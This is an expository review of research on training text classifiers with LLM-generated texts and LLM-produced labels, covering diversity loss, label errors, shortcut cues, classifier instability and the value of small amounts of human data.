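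Kuo and colleagues may have found more evidence that generated texts fit their labels badly. They fine-tuned one BERT model on real financial texts and another on generated ones, then measured how uncertain the label remained given the text. This uncertainty (conditional entropy) was 0.04 for real data and 0.23 for generated data. They interpret the higher figure as greater diversity, but the measure concerns labels, not the variety of texts, and a poor fit between texts and labels would also raise it.

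Wrong labels substantially reduce a classifier's accuracy, and the causal evidence for this is more direct than for most of the other mechanisms. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) used GPT-3 to generate training data for eight classification tasks, with settings that made the texts more varied and the labels less accurate. When they simulated a person correcting every wrong label and left the texts unchanged, the accuracy of the trained classifiers rose by 14.4 points.

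### Why rare kinds of text go missing

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. If a user sends the prompt "write a spam message" 5,000 times, all 5,000 messages come from the same distribution. Because the prompt doesn't specify a type of spam, the model determines the mix, and the most probable type will dominate.

Training chat models on human preferences probably narrows the mix further. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people comparing two equally correct responses tend to favour the one to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability. A model trained on such preferences learns to write more conventional text. However, in the paper's own experiments, some models produced more varied output than the target data on some datasets, so narrowing is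 common but not inevitable.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of narrowing. In a dataset of stories written by GPT-4, 59% began with "Once upon a time", and GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Raising the sampling temperature is an obvious remedy, but it makes bad tokens more likely as well as rare good ones. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose one common opening token for a message has a probability of 98.9%, one rare but valid opening token has 0.1%, and 10,000 useless tokens split the remaining 1% evenly. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increases the probability of the rare opening to 0.4%, but it increases the combined probability of the useless tokens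 to nearly 20%.

Those numbers are invented, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 real models. A few valid tokens had most of the probability, and the other valid tokens were scattered through a long tail of invalid ones. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller models did. Samplers such as top-k and min-p cut off the tail, so they discard valid tokens as well as invalid ones. The losses compound over a text. If a cutoff removed a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% would remain reachable.

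Whether a higher temperature does more good than harm depends on the task. Chung and colleagues found that higher temperatures, within a range of 0.3 to 1.3, produced more varied texts with less accurate labels, but that the classifiers improved on balance. In *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026), temperature strongly affected the variety of earthquake tweets but had little effect on whether they matched the requested location and level of damage. Automatic checks accepted more of the tweets at higher temperatures.

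So there is good evidence that LLMs undersample valid but unusual text. It is very plausible that a text classifier then fails on the types the generator left out, but this is less well tested. Unlike the spam example, none of these studies measured recall separately for types of text that were common, rare or absent in the generated data.

### Near-duplicates and typical texts

Generated text gets more repetitive as a dataset grows. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases each text shares with the others, rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 as the researchers generated more text. A dataset of 5,000 messages may therefore contain far fewer than 5,000 distinct ones. If near copies appear in both the training and test data, they also inflate the test score.

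Even so, models trained on the larger datasets in that study were better at predicting the next word. Repetition makes each additional text less useful, but not necessarily harmful.

Human writing is usually more varied than generated text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a diversity score, based on self-BLEU, of 89.2 for human responses to instructions and 79.6 for generated ones, and finds that vocabulary grows more slowly in generated text. But the generated responses were three times as long on average, which may explain some of the overlap among them. Larger models did not score significantly better on diversity than small ones. Li and colleagues also found lower diversity scores for generated classification data.

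Newer models may not solve the problem either. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that the vocabulary patterns of GPT-4.5 and o4-mini were further from human writing than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the comparison used only one prompt.

Reading a few generated texts may not reveal any of this. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether course reviews were real or generated. The judge flagged 97% of whole generated reviews as synthetic but only 37% of single generated sentences, compared with about 15% of real sentences. Each sentence carried a weak signal that added up over a review. However, the paper argues that this signal is stylistic and unrelated to the opinions a classifier has to learn. If so, it may not harm the classifier.

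To show that low diversity causes harm, researchers have to vary it deliberately. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this for question answering and story completion, creating seven levels of diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others or by giving the generator fewer topics. As diversity rose, the trained models' loss on real test data fell. But models trained on real data did better than those trained on generated data at every level, even when the generated stories were more diverse than the real ones. So diversity matters, at least for these two tasks, but it isn't enough if the generated texts differ from real ones in other ways. I know of no equally direct test for classification in the work covered here.

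### Are generated examples too easy?

Lago and colleagues approached typicality from another direction, by tracking how an encoder learns each example. At every step of training, they recorded the probability that the encoder gave to the example's label. They then calculated three measures:

- Confidence is the average of these probabilities.
- Variability is their standard deviation.
- Correctness is the share of steps at which the right label had the highest probability.

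For example, if a spam message gets probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 over five steps, its confidence is 0.56, its variability 0.19 and its correctness 0.6. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability. Ambiguous examples tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a classifier has the most to learn.

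The generators were Qwen-3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo-3 7B and three sizes of Gemma-3 (4B, 12B and 27B), all small open models from 2024 and 2025. Two of the tasks were text classification: rating movie-review sentences on a five-point scale and identifying the emotions in tweets. Besides the basic prompt and the one with two real examples, the researchers wrote a prompt with easy, ambiguous and hard examples, and another that also asked for ambiguous texts.

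Their near-duplicate filter used Jaccard similarity, the overlap between two texts divided by their combined content, and allowed a maximum of 0.4. If it compared single words, two messages of eight different words each that shared five would score 5/11, or about 0.45, and the filter would remove one of them. It also removed near copies of the human examples.

On both classification tasks, most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. Gemma 27B's movie reviews had groups of easy, ambiguous and hard examples similar to those in the human reviews, but its emotion data lacked the hard examples.

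Prompting changed the data, but it had no consistent or predictable effect on the three measures. Adding two real examples made Llama's and Olmo's movie reviews noticeably easier to classify and Gemma 12B's very slightly harder, as measured by confidence. Asking for ambiguous texts raised variability for Gemma 27B and lowered it a little for Gemma 12B.

Classifiers trained on generated data did much worse than those trained on human data, whatever the prompt. On movie reviews, accuracy was 58.1% with human data and at most 44.1% with generated data. On emotions, it was 59.0% with human data and at most 43.5% with generated data. Near-duplicates can't explain most of these gaps, because the filter had removed the obvious ones. The mix of easy and hard examples can't explain them either, at least for Gemma 27B, whose movie reviews resembled human ones on all three measures. The classifier trained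 on those reviews still reached only 41.6%, so classifiers can learn different things from datasets that are equally hard to learn.

Lago and colleagues then trained classifiers on a third of each dataset, chosen at random or by one of the measures. Accuracy on movie reviews, in percent, was:

| Source of training data | All examples | Random third | Highest confidence | Highest correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
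| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 39.0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 43.0 | 17.6 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 40.4 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 38.3 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 42.4 |
| Humans | 58.1 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 59.3 |

The easiest third of the human data was almost as useful as the full set, while the easiest third of the generated data was usually much worse than the full generated set. We would expect this if the easiest generated reviews were stereotypes. But the emotion results showed the opposite pattern, with the easiest third of Qwen's data scoring higher than all of it (44.4% vs. 40.8%) and the easiest third of the human data scoring 7.5 points lower than the full human set.

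Some of the low scores also look like failed training runs. Both classifiers that scored 17.6% on these reviews scored exactly 20.0% on a second test set of Yelp reviews, which is what a classifier would get by giving the same answer every time on a balanced five-way test. One of them had trained on a random third, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of selection.

Choosing examples with high correctness worked more reliably. It raised Qwen's emotion score from 40.8% to 49.0% and Gemma 12B's movie-review score from 38.3% to 42.4%, though it lowered some other scores. Subsets of the hardest examples generally did worse. On both tasks' original test sets, every selection of generated data scored at least 10 points below the full human dataset.

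### Wording that gives the label away

A language model asked to write text for a given label can fall back on stock phrases. When Proebsting and Poliak asked GPT-4 for sentences that contradicted a description of a scene, it often wrote that the people were swimming in a pool. The phrase appeared more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often.

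Such phrases let a classifier label a hypothesis without comparing it to its premise. It should be impossible to tell whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise without reading both. Yet BERT models that saw only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the generated datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. Human writers also leave clues, but fewer than the LLMs did. A simple word-counting classifier that used only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on every generated dataset, while on the human-written one it barely did better than always guessing the most common label.

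The prompt caused part of the problem. Its example of a neutral hypothesis contained the word "Someone", and Llama used that word in more than 4,000 hypotheses, all of them neutral. Real examples in a prompt can make generated text more realistic but can also introduce new clues to the label.

Proebsting and Poliak show that the clues exist and that a classifier can use them, but they did not test whether the clues make classifiers trained on both sentences do worse on real examples. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) ran a test closer to that question in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* and did not get the result they expected.

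Zhang and Pavlick studied a shortcut that NLI models already learn from human data, assuming that a hypothesis follows from the premise if it uses only words from the premise. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The HANS test set contains examples designed to expose such shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick predicted that training on generated data would raise a model's score on an ordinary test set, MultiNLI, and lower its score on HANS.

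Both the generator and the classifiers were versions of Llama 2 7B. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on MultiNLI's training data and used it to produce 1.8 million examples. They trained six classifiers on different numbers of real examples, from zero to 391,722, and then trained each one further on up to 73,080 generated examples. For comparison, they also trained each classifier further on the same number of real examples.

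The predicted pattern appeared clearly only for the classifier that started with 20,000 real examples. The one that started with the full training set also lost accuracy on HANS, but its score fluctuated too much to support a conclusion. In most settings, additional real data helped more on HANS, or harmed less, than generated data, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected.

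Generated text may mislead a classifier by offering a word-overlap shortcut more often than real text does, even though the shortcut is hardly any more reliable. Hypotheses that used only words from the premise made up 3.9% of generated entailment examples and 1.6% of real ones. They were also more common in the other two classes of generated examples. Among all examples with complete overlap, 92% of the generated ones and 90% of the real ones were entailment.

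Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased dataset in which all the entailment examples, and no others, had complete overlap. The accuracy of classifiers trained on it fell towards zero on the HANS examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Generated data can therefore reinforce a shortcut if the bias is strong enough, but this generator's unfiltered output was far less biased.

The result is reassuring about one shortcut under fairly favourable conditions. Zhang and Pavlick's generator had learned from hundreds of thousands of real examples, and most of their classifiers had trained on real data first. A user with only a prompt and no real data has neither advantage. HANS tests for shortcuts that researchers already knew from human-written data, so it would not detect a classifier that had learned to associate swimming pools with contradiction.

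## What goes wrong when the model supplies only the labels?

When an LLM only labels existing messages, the training data keeps the rare kinds of text that generated data tends to leave out. Lu and Smith (2025) argue in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* that if unlabelled text is plentiful, using the LLM only for labels should work better than having it write the texts too, because this removes one of two sources of error.

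But wrong labels can do more harm than missing texts. The imaginary spam filter in the last section caught 30% of messages from strangers posing as friends in need, even though its training data contained no such messages. If an LLM had labelled a real collection and marked all messages of this kind as legitimate, the filter would have learned to let them through.

### Random and systematic errors

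*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) divides labelling errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors vary unpredictably from text to text, for example because a text is ambiguous or the LLM samples its answers. Systematic errors are consistent, as when an LLM always misclassifies a certain topic.

Suppose an LLM flips 10% of spam labels at random. A message with an 80% chance of being spam then gets the spam label with probability

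0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A classifier trained on enough of these labels will be less confident about the message but will still flag it. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels at random turns a probability p into p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, which stays on the same side of 50% as long as ε is below one half, so the best decision doesn't change. The flips do make the pattern harder to learn, so the classifier needs more examples.

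Suppose the LLM makes just as many mistakes, but all on one kind of text that makes up 10% of the data, such as genuine delivery notices. A classifier that learns the LLM's labels perfectly will be only 90% accurate. Adding more labels from the same LLM won't correct these errors and will make the classifier more confident in them.

In an intermediate case, errors depend on the category but not on the individual text. Suppose a support ticket has a 55% chance of being about logins and a 45% chance of being about passwords. If the LLM mislabels 20% of login tickets as password and 20% of password tickets as billing, the ticket gets the login label 44% of the time and the password label 47% of the time. The best choice under these labels is password, even though the ticket is more likely to be about logins. Such errors can change the best choice for borderline tickets like this one, but not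 for clear-cut ones.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared this kind of error with random label changes. They trained an encoder on 2,818 short messages, each with a question such as which department should handle it. Accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Replacing 10% of the labels at random lowered it by 0.2 points, and replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points. Changing the same number of labels (548) to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs, and an LLM wrote all the messages, including the test set. Khan and Misri also used the test items to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

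Errors that depend on the text seem to be worse still. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's accuracy on news topics dropped by only about 10% after they made 70% of the labels wrong at random. This was possible because, with four topics, the right label still appeared 30% of the time and each wrong one about 23%. On Hausa news, where keyword rules got about half the labels wrong, the drop was as large as 35%. One rule used a list of African countries and capitals to assign texts to the topic "Africa", so its mistakes followed a pattern that BERT could learn.

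The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Hausa training set had about 2,000 texts and the English one had 108,000. But Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues also tracked how well BERT fitted each label. Randomly flipped labels stood out because they were harder for BERT to fit, whereas it learned the wrong labels produced by the rules at about the same rate as the correct ones.

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison, with an LLM as the labeller and the same texts throughout. The task was to choose among nine relations between two things mentioned in a sentence. BERT reached 65.1% accuracy when about half the labels were wrong at random, but only 51.6% when the labels came from Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model that also got about half of them wrong. Moving every wrong label to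 one particular class lowered accuracy further, to 41.0%.

The classifiers also tended to be about as accurate as the LLM that labeled their training data. Llama 3 itself scored 47.5% on the relations test, four points below BERT. On three other tasks, BERT trained on Llama's zero-shot labels scored between 2.8 points below Llama and 0.6 points above it. A small classifier can average out some of the LLM's labeling mistakes, but rarely many in these experiments.

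### Lu and Smith's experiment

Lu and Smith used two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, to label up to 5,000 real texts for each of four tasks. The models classified movie reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) and product listings as books, clothing, electronics or household goods (E-commerce). They also classified sentences from party manifestos as being about the past, present or future (Manifestos), and tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither (Toxic). Each prompt included three labelled examples.

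Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa five times on each set of labels and tested it against gold labels. To measure agreement between the five classifiers, they used Krippendorff's α, treating each trained classifier as if it were a human annotator. All figures below are averages multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Agreement between runs (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Gold | 93.84 | 93.82 | 90.60 |
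| IMDB | Qwen 3B | 93.33 | 93.31 | 89.99 |
| IMDB | Qwen 7B | 92.95 | 92.94 | 87.28 |
| E-commerce | Gold | 96.26 | 96.23 | 96.69 |
| E-commerce | Qwen 3B | 66.05 | 66.62 | 75.04 |
| E-commerce | Qwen 7B | 92.74 | 92.88 | 79.18 |
| Manifestos | Gold | 83.56 | 79.38 | 84.30 |
| Manifestos | Qwen 3B | 66.02 | 41.91 | 52.72 |
| Manifestos | Qwen 7B | 71.51 | 60.62 | 43.75 |
| Toxic | Gold | 91.13 | 75.24 | 84.08 |
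| Toxic | Qwen 3B | 86.86 | 65.18 | 57.29 |
| Toxic | Qwen 7B | 83.89 | 56.53 | 68.49 |

On movie reviews, training on LLM labels lowered the classifier's score by less than a point. On E-commerce, the 3B model's labels lowered it by 30 points, and using the 7B model's labels instead recovered most of that loss. But on Toxic, the classifier trained on the 7B model's labels had lower accuracy and macro-F1 than the one trained on the 3B model's labels.

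Macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy on Manifestos and Toxic. Lu and Smith checked errors by hand and found that both the LLM and the classifier trained on its labels did consistently worse on rare classes. They call this a mild form of model collapse, but "inherited label error" would be a better description, because each classifier was trained only once and its output was never used for further training.

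Their tables don't include the accuracy of the Qwen labels, so we can't tell how much of each loss came from errors in those labels and how much RoBERTa added.

### Why more labels stop helping

Lu and Smith also report that classifiers trained on LLM labels stop improving earlier as the training set grows. Part of their evidence is a plot from an earlier paper by Csanády and colleagues, because their own training sets stopped at 5,000 texts. To explain the plateau, they split the classifier's expected error in two:

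error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

Here P is the true probability of each label given the text, P_S is the LLM's and P̂ is the trained classifier's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. E is the average over training samples. The first term is the error in the LLM's labels, which doesn't change with the number of texts it labels. The second is the error from learning those labels from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. Once the second term is small, almost all the remaining error comes from the first, so the curve flattens.

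The first term counts all label errors, including those that don't change a decision. In the earlier example, random flips moved a probability from 0.8 to 0.74, which gives a KL of about 0.01 and leaves the decision the same. If the LLM had given the message a 30% chance of being spam, the KL would be 0.53 and the decision would be wrong. So the split implies that the classifier's probability estimates will plateau, but accuracy suffers only if the label errors are large or systematic enough to change decisions.

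### Are the classifiers really less stable?

Lu and Smith consider instability perhaps their most concerning finding. On Manifestos, agreement between runs fell from 84.30 with gold labels to 52.72 with the 3B model's labels and 43.75 with the 7B model's. With the 7B labels, all five classifiers agreed on only 30% of the sentences. Retraining such a classifier on the same data could change many individual decisions.

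The paper concludes that larger LLMs don't reduce the problem. That holds for IMDB and Manifestos, but on E-commerce and Toxic, agreement was higher with the 7B labels than with the 3B labels.

Lu and Smith explain the instability by saying that label error amplifies training error. This doesn't follow from their formula, because the second term compares the classifier only with the LLM's labels and would be just as large if those labels were right. The approximation drops a third term in which the two errors interact, so some amplification could come from that term. The second term grows when the LLM's labels are harder to learn, for example because the LLM is inconsistent, but then the instability comes more from random errors than from systematic ones. Lu and Smith acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of how label error affects variance.

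The E-commerce figures support the same conclusion. Each of the five classifiers trained on the 7B labels got about 7.3% of the products wrong, so together they made about 36 errors per 100 products. They disagreed on about 31 of those products, and each disagreement requires at least one error, which leaves only five or six errors. A majority vote fails only when at least three classifiers are wrong, so each failure would use at least two of the remaining errors. A vote among the five would therefore be right on at least 97% of products, better than a single classifier trained on gold labels.

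If those numbers are correct, systematic label errors were not the main problem on E-commerce, because classifiers that had learned the same mistakes would have repeated them. But the numbers may contain errors, since the reported standard deviation of accuracy on Manifestos with labels from the 3B model is 0.00, although half the predictions changed between runs.

Other experiments give the instability finding only limited support. Ye and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy varied less between runs when it was trained on Llama 3's zero-shot labels (a standard deviation of 0.4 points) than on labels containing random errors (2.1 points). Some instability is also normal with unaltered labels. Khan and Misri trained four classifiers on the same data, and all four had accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 9.5% of decisions.

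### Two remedies that use human labels

Lu and Smith tried to repair the 7B model's labels in two ways. Entropy filtering replaces the LLM's most uncertain labels with gold labels. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the classes, which is highest when the LLM gives every class the same probability. They replaced the 5% or 25% of labels with the highest entropy, but did not state which share the published results use. The consistency ensemble has the LLM label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and uses a gold label when the answers differ.

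| Dataset | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, entropy | Accuracy, ensemble | Agreement, 7B | Agreement, entropy | Agreement, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.95 | 93.28 | 93.46 | 87.28 | 89.33 | 89.43 |
| E-commerce | 92.74 | 91.79 | 95.14 | 79.18 | 83.09 | 93.87 |
| Manifestos | 71.51 | 71.06 | 81.58 | 43.75 | 59.80 | 82.55 |
| Toxic | 83.89 | 81.56 | 89.17 | 68.49 | 68.44 | 61.48 |

Entropy filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. This is surprising, because replacing LLM labels with gold ones can only make the labels more accurate. On Manifestos and Toxic, the drop is well within the variation between runs, and macro-F1 rose by 1.9 and 4.9 points. The E-commerce drop is about twice its standard error, so it may be noise too. Still, the filter didn't help much, probably because it missed the harmful labels. An LLM is likely to be confident when it makes a systematic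 error.

The ensemble worked better than Lu and Smith's summary suggests. They write that the two remedies recover "only 60–75%" of the gap to gold labels. Measured by accuracy, the ensemble recovered 57% of the gap on IMDB, 68% on E-commerce, 73% on Toxic and 84% on Manifestos. Measured by macro-F1, it recovered over 90% on both Toxic and Manifestos. Entropy filtering recovered 37% on IMDB and nothing on the other datasets.

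The ensemble made training more stable on three of the four datasets, although they also write that neither remedy stabilises it. It raised agreement on Manifestos from 43.75 to 82.55, almost the level reached with gold labels, and brought E-commerce close to that level too. The standard deviation of accuracy fell on all four datasets. The Toxic results partly support their claim, because agreement fell to 61.48 even though accuracy became much steadier. Neither table has evidence for or against their further claim that the plateau remains.

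The ensemble replaces only labels that change with the prompt. If the LLM makes the same mistake under every prompt, the mistake stays in the training data. So if replacing those labels closed most of the gap, either much of the damage came from labels that weren't consistently wrong, or the ensemble replaced a very large share of the labels. Lu and Smith don't report how many it replaced.

That number also determines the cost, because human labels are usually more expensive than the extra LLM queries Lu and Smith warn about. A fair test would have humans label the same number of randomly chosen texts and measure how much of the gain remains.

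*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) describes a method without human corrections, in which the LLM may give more than one possible label for a text and a smaller model learns to choose one. The method beat GPT-4o's own single labels by 8.8% on a question-classification task.

### Do stronger labellers fix this?

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared much stronger LLMs with crowd workers at detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained four encoders, ten times each, on either 3,800 human labels or labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5-122B.

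With the same number of labels, every encoder trained on GPT-5.2 labels either beat its human-trained version or came within half a point of its macro-F1. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four encoders beat their human-trained versions by 2.4 to 4.5 points, and the fourth was 2.2 points worse. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 and the human ones $316.

However, each human training label came from a single crowd worker, and these workers often disagreed. Each test label combined the votes of at least three workers. So GPT-5.2 did better than one crowd worker's opinion per comment, which is a weaker baseline than the gold labels in Lu and Smith's study.

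Classifiers trained on LLM labels also scored lower than those trained on more careful human labels. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) had two people with security expertise label tweets for concrete threat information, and dropped tweets on which the two disagreed. Four encoders trained on 1,497 of these labels reached F1 scores between 93.5% and 95.4%. Trained on 11,451 labels from Llama 3.3 70B, more than seven times as many, the same encoders reached 92.4% to 93.3%. Llama's own F1 on a sample of similar tweets was 92.3%, so the classifiers again performed about as well as the model that labeled their training data.

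Increasing the number of LLM labels from 1,497 to 11,451 raised one encoder's F1 from 92.4% to 93.1%, still well short of the 95.4% it reached with human labels. Lu and Smith predicted roughly this plateau. Scores varied more between runs with LLM labels than with human labels on two encoders and less on the other two, so there was no general loss of stability.

The 30-point loss on E-commerce is therefore weak evidence about current labellers, and they may not share the instability. But they still make systematic errors. All the LLM setups that Hakimi and colleagues tried, using two models and different prompts or reasoning settings, flagged far too many comments about border control as hostile. Crowd workers considered 33% of these comments hostile, GPT-5.2 82% and Qwen3.5 88%. One typical false alarm was a comment saying that the border "was protected before too".

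The classifiers picked this up. Border control's share of their false alarms was four to five times its share of the test comments, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments were on this topic, so these ratios are imprecise. The small number also explains why the problem barely affects overall scores; leaving those comments out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.4 points.

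Classifiers trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the encoder, the share of errors made with more than 90% confidence was 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels, 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. In Khan and Misri's experiment, randomly flipping labels instead made the classifier underconfident. If moderators review only the comments a classifier is unsure about, they will see fewer of the mistakes it learned from an LLM.

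Newer models still make errors that depend on the kind of text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports how well LLM labels matched a human's, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. For GPT-5.4 with a good prompt, κ was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on answers cut off partway. A second human scored 0.83 and 0.75, respectively. With a different prompt, GPT-5.4's κ on complete answers was 0.30.

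The prompt also affected the labels in Hakimi and colleagues' study. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment was hostile, it flagged 30% of comments. When they asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively, it flagged 22%, about the same as the human rate in the test set. With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt raised the classifiers' macro-F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points. So some systematic errors come from the instructions and are easy to fix, if there are human labels to check against.

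Changing the classifier doesn't help much. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), which studies LLM labels for Bengali social media, found that the labels' biases affected models from small encoders to large LLMs in nearly the same way. The models scored well where one default label dominated and failed on classes that humans had identified.

A second LLM can expose some of the first one's errors, but not the ones they share. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing an LLM to label data means choosing a particular pattern of errors, because even frontier models disagree. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were still correlated when it used each vendor's higher-tier model.

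Both patterns appear in the TikTok data. Among only 22 comments telling people to stay away or get out, GPT-5.2 flagged 4%, the same as the crowd workers, while Qwen3.5 flagged 41%. Comparing the two LLMs would have revealed that problem without human labels, but much less about border control, where both models flagged more than 80% of the comments.

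## How much real data is needed, and when does generated data help?

Most people can use both real and generated data. Someone building a spam filter, for example, can usually label a hundred or so messages by hand, even if thousands would be too many. The practical questions are how much those few examples help and whether adding generated data helps further.

### Replacing real data step by step

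Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the training set the same size and gradually replaced human examples with generated ones. They used four question-answering datasets and four for fact verification or inference (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY). In the second group, a classifier reads an evidence text and decides whether it supports a claim. They generated new claims about the same evidence texts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model when they ran it in August and September 2024. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which is far larger than BERT, and tested it on the original test sets.

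On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. Further tests of mixes with very little human data used 5,000 training examples per dataset (500 for SciFact). Models trained on 125 human and 4,875 generated examples did reliably better than models trained on 5,000 generated ones. With 3,000 examples in total, 75 human examples were enough to help. With 1,000, 25 human examples usually helped, but the results were less stable. The pattern also held with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, though both are far behind current models.

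The "purely synthetic" data still relied on human input. The evidence texts were real, and each prompt included three examples from the human training set. Ashok and May also fixed the label proportions, because otherwise about 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets. Even with this input, training on a few real examples helped.

Those examples probably taught the model, in part, what form an answer should take. On CoQA, one of the question-answering datasets, 36.2% of answers exactly matched the expected one when 90% of the training data was generated, but only 13.6% did when all of it was. Two looser measures count how often the model's answer contains the expected one and how often the expected answer contains the model's. One fell by about half and the other didn't change, which suggests that many answers were the wrong length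 rather than simply wrong.

For the classification datasets, the best clue comes from tests on a dataset that the model had not trained on. Accuracy, in percent, depended on the generated share of the training data as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI, SciFact | FEVER | 83.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| FEVER, SciFact | WANLI | 70.0 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
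| FEVER, WANLI | SciFact | 71.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

On WANLI, replacing the first quarter of the human data lowered the score by 2.4 points and replacing the last quarter lowered it by 0.5, so there was no sudden drop at the end. Ashok and May conclude that a little human data has an outsized effect only when it comes from the same source as the test data. The 125 examples may mostly teach the habits of one dataset, such as how its writers phrase a false claim. That is useful if the classifier will be used on similar text. But spam changes over time, so someone building a spam filter shouldn't assume that 90% of the real data is dispensable.

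### What 200 human examples are worth

Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They trained models on generated datasets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

y = a₀ + a₁ ln x

Here x is the number of generated examples and y is the score. They then added 200 human examples to a generated dataset, measured the new score y\*, and solved the equation for the size of a purely generated dataset that would reach it:

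x\* = exp((y\* − a₀) / a₁)

The human examples are worth x\* − x additional generated ones. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in accuracy because x\* = x × exp(Δ / a₁), where Δ is the number of points by which y\* exceeds the curve. On a hypothetical curve with a₁ = 2, doubling the data adds about 1.4 points. If adding 200 human examples to 3,000 generated ones raises accuracy by 3.5 points, the human examples are worth about 14,300 generated ones. If the gain is 4.5 points, they are worth about 25,500, so a one-point difference, which could easily be noise, nearly doubles the estimate.

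On WANLI, 200 human examples were worth an estimated 17,671 generated ones on average, with a median of 16,905 and the middle half of estimates between 9,711 and 22,931. On FEVER, the mean was 1,155 and the median 237, close to one generated example for each human one. Ashok and May write that across all datasets, 200 human examples are usually worth at least ten times as many generated ones, but the FEVER figures don't support that. They explain that accuracy on FEVER had levelled off, so extra data of either kind added little. Accuracy still reached that level sooner with human data. Adding 200 human examples to 3,000 generated ones brought it to 89.25%, and generated data alone needed at least 2,000 more examples to match that.

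GPT-3 wrote the first drafts of the "human" examples in the WANLI comparison. The drafts were filtered automatically, and people then revised and labelled those that remained. The examples' advantage may therefore come from the selection, revision and labelling.

The break-even price follows from the number of examples. Let h be the price of a human example and g the price of a generated one. Human examples are the cheaper way to get the same gain if

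200h < 17,671g, or h / g < 88

On WANLI, human annotation is worth paying for if a human example costs less than about 88 times as much as a generated one. The median estimate gives a limit of 85, and the middle half of the estimates gives limits from 49 to 115.

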